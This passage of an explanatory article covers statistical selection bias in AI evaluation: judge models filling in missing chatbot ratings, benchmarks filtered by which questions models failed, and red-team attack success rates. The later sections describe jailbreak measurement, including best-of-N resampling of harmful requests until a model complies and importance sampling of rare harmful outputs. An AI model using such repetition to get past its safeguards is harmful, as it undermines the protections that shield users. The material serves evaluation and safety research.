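If each rating of one, two or three stars represents a₁, a₂ or a₃ conversations, the equations are

40a₁ + 36a₂ + 160a₃ = 6,200

160a₁ + 24a₂ + 40a₃ = 3,800.

The true values of 10, 50 and 25 fit, but so do many others. Since each rating represents at least its own conversation, no value can be below 1. The values that meet these conditions give averages from 2.12 stars (with 1, 140 and 7) to 2.40 (with 14.9, 1 and 34.8). The true average is 2.30. Without the judge, the worst-case bounds would be 1.05 and 2.95.

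Finding these two extremes is a pair of linear programs, which minimise and maximise a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Let α(f, y) be the share of all conversations with verdict f and an observed rating of y stars, α(y) its total over all verdicts, and β(f) the share with verdict f and no rating. The unknown w(y) is the number of unrated conversations that each y-star rating represents. The programs find the lowest and highest values of

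Σ y · α(y) · (1 + w(y)), summed over y,

subject to

Σ α(f, y) · w(y) = β(f) for every verdict f, and w(y) ≥ 0.

The constraints require the scaled-up ratings to match the number of unrated conversations that received each verdict. If features of the cases were recorded, the evaluator solves the programs separately for each kind of case and averages the results.

The judge can be inaccurate because its verdict never replaces a rating. The programs use only the distribution of verdicts at each rating level, which they take from the data. A judge that always scores one star too low is therefore as useful as a perfect one. A judge whose verdicts are pure noise also meets the assumption, but its constraints all repeat the same information, so the range is no narrower than without a judge. A more informative judge usually gives a narrower range, and the range becomes a single point when completeness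 holds.

The true value can lie anywhere in the range. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, with a six-point rating and a yes/no measurement, the range was 3.89 to 4.13 and the true average was 3.90.

### 3,300 customer-service dialogues

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 Chinese dialogues between customers and automated systems at the online retailer JD.com. Independent annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, and these ratings served as the truth. To decide which ratings to hide, Chen and colleagues paired each dialogue with a randomly chosen persona and had a language model, playing that persona, estimate the probability of leaving a rating. They used those probabilities to draw at random which dialogues kept their ratings, and repeated the draw 100 times for each setting.

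Other prompts produced the shadow variables by having a model judge the dialogue as the specific customer, a typical customer or a service auditor. The questions covered overall quality, how well the system handled the request, and whether the customer's problem was solved. In total there were 12 prompts, three judge models and three models that simulated responses.

The ranges averaged 0.23 stars wide, compared with 2.05 without a shadow variable, a reduction of about 89%. An earlier version, *Partial Identification under Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026), reported a reduction of 75–83%. On average, the midpoints of the ranges missed the true average by 0.06 stars, about 41% less than classical methods for data missing not at random (MNAR). One of these methods, the Heckman correction, used the judge's score to predict who rates. A score that tracks the outcome is the opposite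 of the instrument the correction needs, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the correction would perform with a valid one.

The 2.05-star width also implies that only about half of the ratings were missing. Deployed chatbots are typically missing at least 95% of their ratings, so the gain might be smaller for them.

Chen and colleagues had every true rating, so they could check the key assumption by testing whether the judge's score was related to who responded within each rating level. They found no significant relationship in about 75% of the combinations of prompt and models. The figure should be about 95% if the assumption held exactly, so some of the judges violated it. The violations looked modest. For every prompt, cases with the same true rating but different judge scores differed in response probability by less than 4.5 percentage points on average. A gap of that size is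 small when half of all users respond, but it would be very large for the chatbot whose satisfied users rate only 2% of the time.

Prompts that included the persona tended to predict ratings better, but they were also more likely to pick up traits that affect whether someone responds. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend impersonal, factual questions, such as whether the system solved the problem.

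The design also made the assumption easier to meet than it would be in practice. Personas were assigned at random and were unrelated to what the customer wrote, so a persona's bad temper could make a rating more likely without affecting the dialogue. A real customer's temper can affect both what they write and whether they leave a rating.

### When rude users rate more often

Suppose that in the good/bad chatbot example, rude users rate three times as often as equally satisfied polite users. Rude users account for a tenth of the good conversations and a quarter of the bad ones. The judge approves 30% of rude users' good conversations and 15% of their bad ones, compared with 80% and 35% for polite users.

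Overall, the judge still approves 75% of good conversations and 30% of bad ones. But rude users are overrepresented in the rated conversations, so the judge's approval rates there are 67.5% and 25%. The formula then gives (0.66 − 0.25) / (0.675 − 0.25) = 96%, while the true share of good conversations is 80%.

Rudeness that only reflects dissatisfaction would not cause this error. In one of the JD.com dialogues, a customer who can't find a service centre asks the system "Are you crazy?", and all three annotators gave the dialogue the lowest score. The assumption fails only if, among equally satisfied users, rudeness affects both the verdict and the chance of a rating. If the operator recorded rudeness and solved the equations separately for rude and polite users, the answer would again be 80%.

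Length could cause the same problem if it influences the judge and also affects whether equally satisfied users leave a rating. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, judge models favoured longer responses by 17.3% and human judges by 12.9%. But a GPT-5 judge in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures* (2026) tended to score longer replies to complaints lower, so an operator can't assume the direction of the bias.

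A judge's error rates can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged answers to MMLU-Pro biology questions. The gap between its approval rates for correct and incorrect answers was 53 percentage points when Qwen 2.5 7B wrote them and 18 points when Gemma 3 12B did. In that subject, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates could make the better model appear worse, with high statistical confidence. A chatbot operator who switches between models should record which one wrote each answer, both for this reason and because users of one model may rate answers more often.

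The assumption is especially hard to meet when the filter is itself a model that predicts the outcome. Bücker proves that if such a filter selects cases by its predicted score, no feature that affects the score can be a shadow variable. Features that help the filter predict the outcome normally affect the score, so the most informative ones are ruled out. In the German bank's data, only the credit bureau score, out of 13 characteristics on the scorecard, predicted default strongly, and it also strongly affected acceptance. A usable shadow variable would have to contain information that the filter couldn't use.

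An operator can't check the assumption directly, because that would mean comparing the judge's verdicts on rated and unrated conversations with the same level of satisfaction, and satisfaction is unknown for the unrated ones. d'Haultfoeuille shows that the data can sometimes refute the assumption, because the equations may contradict each other or imply response rates above 100%. Passing this test proves little, though. In the rudeness example, the implied response rates of 1.7% for satisfied users and 57% for dissatisfied ones are possible but wrong.

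Chen and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity parameter, which lets the odds of not rating vary with the verdict among equally satisfied users. In the rudeness example, those odds differ from their average by a factor of at most 1.31, so allowing for that factor would widen the range enough to include the true 80%. The operator could estimate the factor by surveying a random sample of the users who did not rate, but the survey would also measure their satisfaction directly.

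## Can scores be corrected when questions were kept because models failed them?

A judge model can help with unrated conversations because the operator still has their text. But benchmark questions that models solved are often missing because builders delete them to keep a test difficult.

On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and the leading models of early 2024 were still at 86% to 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore built a harder version, *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small open models on MMLU, four of them versions of Llama 2, and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly. They also added new questions and raised the number of answer options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o scored 87.4% on MMLU and 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, but the new questions and extra options account for part of that drop. Similarly, BigCodeBench-Hard,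 a set of 148 tasks from the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, includes only tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved, among other criteria.

An older method, adversarial filtering, usually relies on one model. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a version called AFLite in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the examples, removes the examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few examples qualify for removal. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest of 18 models, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

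In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied a panel rule to questions that people find easy. In May and June 2026 they gave each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it if any of the 20 answers was wrong. They then wrote variants of the surviving questions and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. After human checks, 544 questions remained. The five best models now answer 96% to 98% of them correctly.

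### Difficulty and luck

Suppose a builder has 1,000 questions. A model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The builder runs the model once on each question and keeps the ones it fails, about 50 easy questions and 450 hard ones.

| Questions | Run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Any | 50% |
| The 500 kept | A new run | 18% |
| The 500 kept | The run used for filtering | 0% |

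The drop from 50% to 18% is due to difficulty, because hard questions make up 90% of the kept set but only half of the pool. The drop from 18% to 0% is due to luck, because on a new run the model will solve about 45 of the 50 easy questions and 45 of the 450 hard ones. This recovery is an example of regression to the mean.

How much is due to each depends on how widely difficulty varies. If p is the model's chance of solving a question and μ is the average of p over the pool, the expected score on a new run is

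μ − Var(p) / (1 − μ),

which here is 0.5 − 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.18. If the model had a 50% chance on every question, the variance would be zero and a new run would give 50%, so the whole drop would be luck. If it always solved half of the questions and never solved the rest, a new run would give 0% again, and the whole drop would be difficulty.

When questions are kept because a model failed them, some of those failures were bad luck. This lowers only that model's score, and running the model again on the same questions removes the effect, provided that its answers vary from run to run. The kept questions also tend to be harder, which lowers the score of every model that struggles with them, and rerunning doesn't correct for that.

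The filter in Humanity's First Exam was mild. A question that all five models solve 95% of the time still has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in 20, so the benchmark may contain many questions that models nearly always get right. Kelly and colleagues also scored new answers rather than the ones used for filtering. GPT-5.5, which was in the original panel, scored 84.5% on these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 60.0%.

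Comparing GPT-5.5 with the newest models is slightly unfair to GPT-5.5, because its mistakes helped choose the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%. Neither was on the panel that filtered the questions, so panel membership does not explain the improvement of about 11 points between them. But that improvement was measured only on questions that a model had got wrong in mid-2026. Kelly and colleagues caution that these are not a uniform sample of everyday queries, and their published count of discarded questions leaves out those the panel removed.

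The benchmark's human score is also partly due to luck. Four people answered each of the 315 original questions, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues then kept the 251 questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly, and 90.8% of the original answers to those questions were correct. A later audit reduced the set to 136 questions and left the figure at 90.8%, so the entire increase came from selecting questions by the answers being scored. Some of the increase reflects easier questions, but new people answering the same questions would probably score somewhat lower.

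Keeping only the questions a model failed also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose a model can solve 95% of 1,000 questions, but 20 of them have a wrong answer in the key. The model fails about 49 sound questions and is marked wrong on nearly all of the 20 faulty ones. Faulty questions are then 2% of the pool but 29% of the failures. Relatedly, Phang and colleagues found that human annotators agreed less on the examples AFLite kept than on the full dataset, and less still when a stronger model did the filtering. Builders can remove faulty questions by hand, but it takes a lot of work. The audit of Humanity's First Exam discarded 115 of 251 question families, for reasons that included ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers and variants that changed the task.

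### When weighting can recover the pool score

In the example with 1,000 questions, every question had some chance of staying: 10% for an easy one and 90% for a hard one. An evaluator could estimate these chances by rerunning the model many times on the kept questions. Inverse probability weighting would then count each easy question ten times and each hard one 1.11 times, so the 50 easy and 450 hard questions would represent 500 of each. The weighted score would be 50%, the correct score for the pool.

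Adding 200 questions that the model always solves raises the pool score to 58%, but the filter removes all of them, so the weighted score is still 50%. The kept questions look the same whether the builder removed 200 such questions, 2,000 or none. This failure of positivity may affect most of the pool for a strong model, because builders turn to filtering when models already solve nearly everything.

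Panel rules such as MMLU-Pro's leave even less data for a correction, because they remove every question that more than a set number of models answer correctly. We could treat the panel's answers as random draws and weight each surviving question by the inverse of its chance of surviving, but the weights would be extreme. If each of the eight models had an independent 90% chance of solving a question, the question would survive about once in 200 times, so each survivor would need a weight of about 200.

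If the builder publishes the discarded questions, an evaluator can run a new model on all or a random sample of them, then average its scores on the kept and discarded questions, weighting each score by the full size of its set.

Publishing only the panel's votes helps less. The votes give the exact pool scores of the panel models and the share of questions removed, which is enough to calculate worst-case bounds for any other model. In the original example, a model that scores 18% on the kept half must score between 9% and 59% on the whole pool. If the removed questions are at least as easy for it as the kept ones, the range is 18% to 59%. To get a single number, the evaluator could measure how the model's success rises with the number of panel models that solved a question, and extend that trend to the removed questions. But the trend might not continue, and the evaluator can't check this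 using the kept questions.

### The cost of having a vote

The luck component is why a panel member's own vote can never raise its score. Li's proof compares two panels that differ in one seat, held by model *m* on one panel and by an outside model *u* on the other. The panels make different decisions only on questions where the other members' votes don't settle the result and *m* and *u* disagree. Giving *m* the seat instead of *u* can therefore only add questions that *m* failed and remove questions that *m* solved.

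Let *e* be the number of questions that stay only because *m* voted, and *l* the number that stay only because *u* did. If the first panel keeps *n* questions in total, and *m* would score *s* on the set chosen with *u* in its seat, then *m*'s own vote lowers its score by

[ e · s + l · (1 − s) ] / n.

This can't be negative, whatever the threshold or the other models on the panel. Suppose *m* solves 40 of 100 questions when *u* votes, and that *m*'s own vote replaces five questions it solved with five it failed. Its score falls to 35%, and the formula gives (5 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.05, or 5 points.

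To measure the penalty in practice, Li drew random panels of models from archived benchmark results. Li replaced one member with an outside model, recorded how much that member's score rose, and subtracted the rise when the outside model replaced a different member instead. On BigCodeBench, the penalty was roughly inversely proportional to panel size, at 4.07 points with 8 models and 0.39 with 96. On MMLU it fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with 8 models to 1.03 with 64.

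The identity covers only the answers used in the vote. BigCodeBench has two prompt formats: Complete, which describes a task in detail, and Instruct, which gives a shorter instruction. When panels of eight models voted with their Complete answers, members lost 4.05 points on those answers and 1.24 points on their Instruct answers, which were not used in the vote. Across panel sizes, about a third of the penalty carried over to the other format. That third came from weaknesses that a model has in both formats, and the rest was specific to the answers used in the vote. Retesting a panel member with new prompts should therefore remove most of its disadvantage, but not all of it.

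Models related to the panel's members can also lose points. For each of seven model lines, such as Qwen, Li compared a panel of eight models, four of them from that line, with a panel that had only one. The line's models that had never voted scored 0.66 points lower on the questions chosen by the first panel, relative to similar models from other lines. The effect was detectable in six of the seven lines but always below one point. A larger panel doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because it may include more models from the same line.

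For MMLU-Pro, Li had to rely on archived MMLU results for five of the eight models. On the questions that MMLU-Pro retained, these five scored on average 1.68 points lower than outside systems with similar overall accuracy. None of 53,130 groups of five outside systems showed a gap that large. Results varied widely among the five models, with Llama-2-13B 5.36 points below the comparison systems and Yi-6B 1.06 points above.

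On MMLU-Pro's own versions of the questions, with up to ten options, the estimate was similar at 1.57 points. But about 14% of comparison groups had a gap at least that large, so this result could be ordinary variation between models. Neither figure separates the effect of voting from that of the later expert review.

### A safety benchmark that kept the refusals

Some filters keep the cases that models handled well. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether users can talk chatbots into violating Japanese medical ethics. They had language models write 3,350 harmful questions, put them to five other models, and kept the 1,935 that at least two of the five refused. Refusing is the right response, so if one of the five is scored on the same answers used for filtering, its own vote can only raise its score. Keeping questions because models failed them, or attack prompts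 because they worked, has the opposite effect.

The final benchmark doesn't score those answers. Liu and colleagues turned each question into longer conversations that approach the harmful request gradually, so the algebra no longer determines the direction of the bias. They tested for bias by comparing 15 models from the five developer families on the panel with three models from other families. The 15 models averaged about 7.3 on a ten-point safety scale, and the other three averaged about 6.2. A rank test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), while a bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 0.03 to 2.11.

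Liu and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect real differences in safety. Only the Claude and GPT families scored clearly above the three outside models, and the Gemini and DeepSeek families scored below them. Claude Sonnet 4, the one model used in both the filter and the evaluation, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. But a family can be unusually safe and also benefit from the filter, and Opus 4.1 may be safer than Sonnet 4. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the test has little statistical power with only three outside models.

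Comparing each model with itself would be more informative. The five models' refusals of the original 3,350 questions show which questions would have been kept without a given model's vote. An evaluator could score that model on conversations built from the questions kept with its vote and on conversations built from those kept without it, so that differences in safety between model families would not affect the comparison.

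The 1,415 discarded questions may matter more than any advantage for the panel. The filter treats refusals as evidence that a question is harmful. If a question is harmful but worded so that four of the five models answer it, the filter discards it. The benchmark would then leave out some of the requests that models are worst at recognising, and could overstate the safety of every model, including the three from outside the panel. Medical professionals reviewed the final test set, and a similar review of some discarded questions would show how many of those were harmful.

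### When rankings survive

Builders often defend filtered benchmarks as a way to rank models, even if the scores themselves have no wider meaning. This can work, but not always. Suppose two new models take the test of 1,000 questions that an earlier model filtered:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole pool | Kept half | Removed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 57.5% | 27.5% | 87.5% |
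| Model B | 85% | 25% | 55% | 31% | 79% |

Model A is better on the whole pool, but B is better on the kept questions because most of them are hard. If A had been at least as good as B on both easy and hard questions, the ranking would not have reversed.

An evaluator who can't see the removed questions can still calculate how different they would have to be to reverse a ranking. If W is the share of questions removed, the lead in the pool is

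(1 − W) × (lead on kept questions) + W × (lead on removed questions).

Li derives a break-even threshold from this: the order reverses if the lead is smaller on the removed questions than on the kept ones by more than

(lead on kept questions) / W.

Model B leads by 3.5 points on the kept half, so the threshold is 3.5 / 0.5 = 7 points. B trails by 8.5 points on the removed half. That is a change of 12 points, which exceeds the threshold, so the order reverses. The threshold is a breakdown value, and the evaluator needs only W to calculate it. The evaluator still has to judge whether a change that large is plausible.

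The threshold gives little protection when W is large. BigCodeBench-Hard leaves out 87% of BigCodeBench, so a 4-point lead on the hard tasks disappears on the full set if the other model leads by 0.6 points on the rest. The full set is public, so Li could compare the two orders. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 had a different order on the hard tasks than on the full set, but none of these reversals was statistically clear. Random sets of 148 tasks typically reverse between 615 and 975 pairs.

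Li found one clear reversal in WN18RR, a benchmark for predicting links between dictionary entries, where a fixed rule, not a model, had excluded 63% of the entries. The model DistMult led another model, ConvE, by 0.0057 in AUC, a measure of how often a model ranks the right answer above a wrong one. The actual change of 0.0253 exceeded the threshold of 0.0090, so ConvE was ahead once the missing entries were restored. This reversal, the only one among 15 pairs, disappeared when Li reweighted the missing entries to have as many links as the kept ones. It also didn't occur under another common metric, which averages the reciprocal of the right answer's rank. Li also shows that no such threshold exists for that metric when the filter removes candidate answers within each question.

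Rankings are least reliable when scores are close to chance. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, the strongest filters left all models' MNLI scores within about ten points of each other, and the order depended heavily on which model did the filtering. On two multiple-choice tests where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not in a consistent order. Almost every model fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as it did, and none rose.

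Li found much the same on the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro retained. Among 75 systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs changed order, compared with 16 to 39 for random sets of questions. But many of the weaker systems scored between 24% and 27% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so their order was mostly noise. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random sets. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

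No reversal among the 75 systems was statistically clear. When Li added 79 systems derived from the panel models, there were 36 clear reversals, and the system that fell behind was always a descendant of Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B. The Llama 2 line had four of the panel's eight votes. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Of 770 pairs of a Llama-2-7B descendant and an unrelated system, 315 changed order, compared with 34 to 44 for question sets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and position of the correct answer. But the matched sets were still slightly easier, and the later expert review might have contributed, so Li doesn't attribute the difference to the panel.

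A ranking on a filtered benchmark is therefore most credible for models that score well above chance, are not closely related to any model on the panel, and differ by more than sampling error. The top models on Humanity's First Exam easily meet the first condition, but not always the third. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 97.3%, each with a margin of error of 1.5 points.

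## What does a success rate on selected red-team prompts measure?

Red teams keep the prompts that make a model misbehave, much as benchmark builders keep the questions that models fail. Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this name is misleading, because the figure is usually the share of goals (harmful requests) achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Testers may try many prompts or collect many answers for each goal.

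For the success rate to estimate a defined quantity, a study has to state which goals it covers, how common each one is, what counts as success, and the attacker's conditions, such as the number of tries and the access to the model. The estimand is then the probability that an attacker under those conditions achieves a goal drawn from that distribution of goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this requirement if it compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately estimate its own estimand. Poorly chosen prompts can violate this requirement even before any attack is applied. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had treated as breaking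 OpenAI's rules on political activity. Only one clearly asked for a violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on such prompts may show only that a model answers acceptable questions.

### One success in many tries

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined Huang and colleagues' comparison of two jailbreaks (methods for getting past a model's safety training), which had success rates of 89% and 31%. But the first method collected 392 answers per goal and submitted the most harmful-looking one for grading, while the second collected a single answer. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

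They then measured the effect of repetition by testing Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 harmful requests under 49 settings, some of which made its answers more random. They collected 49 answers per request under each setting. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. When one harmful answer out of 49 counted as a success, the rate climbed as randomness increased. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, and with a small chance on each try, the chance of at least one success grows quickly with repetition.

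In another test, Llama 2 7B Chat answered each of a set of plain requests 50 times, with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on this model, using about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition may account for much of the jailbreak's success.

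An average over single tries doesn't determine the rate over many tries:

| How the chance varies between goals | One try | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% |
| A tenth of goals have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 10% |
| One goal in 100 always succeeds, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this variation from logged successes and failures. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If S(n) is the success rate within n tries, the rate within a larger number N is approximately

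S(N) = 1 − (1 − S(n)) · (n/N)^α.

The parameter α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many goals have almost no chance of being achieved. For example, if attackers achieve 60% of goals within 100 tries and α is 0.3, they should achieve about 80% within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. With 100 tries per goal, they predicted the rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^N to each goal's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, because the formula predicts a rate of zero for any goal with no successes in 100 tries. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single try but better by 15 tries.

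The method needs a record of failures as well as successes, and it assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure would violate that assumption.

### Prompts that worked on an older model

Red teams often save successful prompts and use them to test the next model. Suppose 500 prompts each work 20% of the time on the old model and never on the new one, while another 500 do the reverse. Over all 1,000 prompts, attacks succeed 10% of the time on each model. The team tries each prompt once on the old model and keeps the roughly 100 that work. These all come from the first 500, so none of them work on the new model, and it looks perfectly safe.

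The saved prompts originally had a 100% success rate against the old model, partly by luck, and regression to the mean would lower it to 20% on a rerun. But the rerun would still make the new model look safer than the old one, because the team saved prompts that exploited the old model's weaknesses. To compare the models fairly, the team has to run both on the discarded prompts too, or on prompts that neither model helped select.

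### When one judge picks and grades

Collecting more answers per goal also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time. If one flagged answer counts as a successful attack, a model that gives only harmless answers would appear to fail on 63% of goals with 100 tries each.

A study can instead have a separate scorer pick the most harmful-looking answer and have the judge grade only that one. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, this lowered success rates only modestly. The judge may have made few mistakes, but it was trained so similarly to the scorer that the two probably shared many of them.

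A judge can also make different mistakes on different models, as in Fiedler's tests on biology questions. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens, for instance, if the judge catches 76% of one model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the other model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. An evaluator could have people label a random sample of each model's answers and then correct each rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. This requires the answers themselves, and Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail they needed.

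### Weighting attempts that a program drew

Evaluators can correct for selection by weighting if a program draws the attempts with known probabilities and logs all of them. This is called importance sampling. The evaluator deliberately samples from a process that produces harmful answers too often, and gives each answer x the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the original model would give that answer and q(x) is its probability under the sampling process. The estimated harm rate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of samples. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each was 2,000 times as likely under the sampling process as under the original model. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator had taken 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones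 at all.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) samples from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers. The resulting estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The paper also shows that testing one answer per request can miss many requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, choosing the most likely next word at every step, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% got at least one.

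Importance sampling requires the altered copy to have some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original could give, a condition called positivity. Estimates can go wrong if the definition of harm changes later. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, then reused the same samples with looser definitions of toxicity. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 3% off under the original definition but 58% too low under the loosest, because the method had concentrated on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that now counted.

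Liu and colleagues propose an alternative that samples only from the original model. At intervals, it copies unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. The versions they tested stayed within about 15% of the reference value under every definition. But single runs can be unreliable. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the estimates from 40 runs varied by more than the probability itself.

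An unbiased method can still be wrong almost every time. For example, a method is right on average if its estimate is zero 99 times out of 100 and 100 times the true value once. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied events in small models with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They report that importance sampling often finds no examples and so gives an estimate of zero. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error would do more harm. Someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while an evaluator who wants to avoid false alarms may prefer one with less bias.

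Angell's and Liu's methods estimate the harm rate for one exact wording of a request. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, the probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from 0.02% to 45%. Estimating a rate over many prompts therefore requires a distribution of prompts as well as of answers.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) define such a distribution with a program that turns random numbers into prompts. They keep the prompts with the most severe results, generate similar ones, and repeat, tracking the fraction kept each time. If they keep the most severe tenth three times and 30% of the final set crosses the threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.03%. The method needs only a model's answers, so they could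 use it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long ones. But these probabilities apply to the program's prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Human testers follow hunches and adapt to each answer, so nobody can calculate q(x), the probability that they would write a particular prompt x. Without q(x), there is no valid way to weight the prompts. Grouping prompts by topic and reweighting the topics wouldn't solve this, because within each topic testers still look for the prompts most likely to work.

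The company could measure the share of testers who succeed rather than the share of prompts that do. If it picks testers at random from a pool and gives each an hour, that share is an unbiased estimate of the share of the whole pool who would succeed in an hour. The company would still need a record of the testers who failed.

A count of all attempts also lets a team calculate worst-case bounds on the success rate when some results are missing. Suppose a log contains 1,000 attempts, 30 of them successful, and the team knows that it lost the results of another 200. The success rate across all 1,200 attempts is 2.5% if every lost attempt failed and about 19% if every one succeeded.

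Programs that search for bad behaviour can also discard failed attempts, but their developers can more easily report how many there were. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes questions in versions that differ only in a person's sex, race or religion. A judge model scores the answers for unjustified differences, and the program revises the questions to raise the score. It saves only the questions that score above a threshold.

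| Attribute | Questions explored | Questions saved | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 5,126 | 266 | 5.2% |
| Race | 11,521 | 223 | 1.9% |
| Religion | 8,140 | 247 | 3.0% |

Staab and colleagues removed duplicates and weak questions and added some from an earlier run, which left a benchmark of 407 questions. More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of nine models. This figure depends on selection in two ways, because the program had searched for questions that elicit bias and a question counted if any one of the nine models gave a biased answer. It doesn't measure how often a typical user would get a biased answer.

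We can't learn this from the shares of questions saved either, because they measure how productive the search was, and the search aimed for about 50 questions per model and attribute. Staab and colleagues note that many unsaved questions were relevant and well written but happened not to elicit bias. If those questions still exist, an evaluator could run a new model on a random sample of them. If not, the evaluator has only the benchmark, which covers less than 2% of the questions explored, so worst-case bounds on the new model's rate over all of them would be about 98 percentage points apart.

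Staab and colleagues avoided one source of unfairness by leaving the models that helped select the questions out of the final comparison. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare the nine models on these questions, even though it can't measure a general rate of bias.

### Looking for the worst case

Many red teamers would object that they aren't trying to estimate an average, so they have no bias to correct. Attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million reliably gets dangerous help, attackers can share it. An average over the million prompts would still put the risk near zero. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red teaming serves as an "existence proof", which finds examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. Eshra and colleagues agree that automated searches can find extreme failures, but say that searching this way "forfeits the probabilistic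 interpretation".

The objection is convincing for deliberate misuse, but less so for harm that ordinary users encounter by accident. Liu, Didier and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that scale, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day. An evaluator can't estimate such a rate from a collection of successful attacks, because those prompts don't represent real use.

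Even a worst case depends on how many prompts it covers. Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of n future requests has a probability of harm above some level τ:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ,

where F(τ) is the share of requests at or below that level. If one request in 1,000 is above it, the chance of meeting at least one among 1,000 requests is 63%. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This works if future requests come from the same distribution, but attackers who search for weaknesses will change the distribution.

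A red team that has records only of successful attacks can still claim that the model is capable of the behaviour, once someone has confirmed that the answers are harmful, and that the worst case is at least as bad as the worst example found. It can't conclude from a lower number of successful attacks that another model is safer, unless it searched both models equally hard and used a judge that is equally reliable on both.

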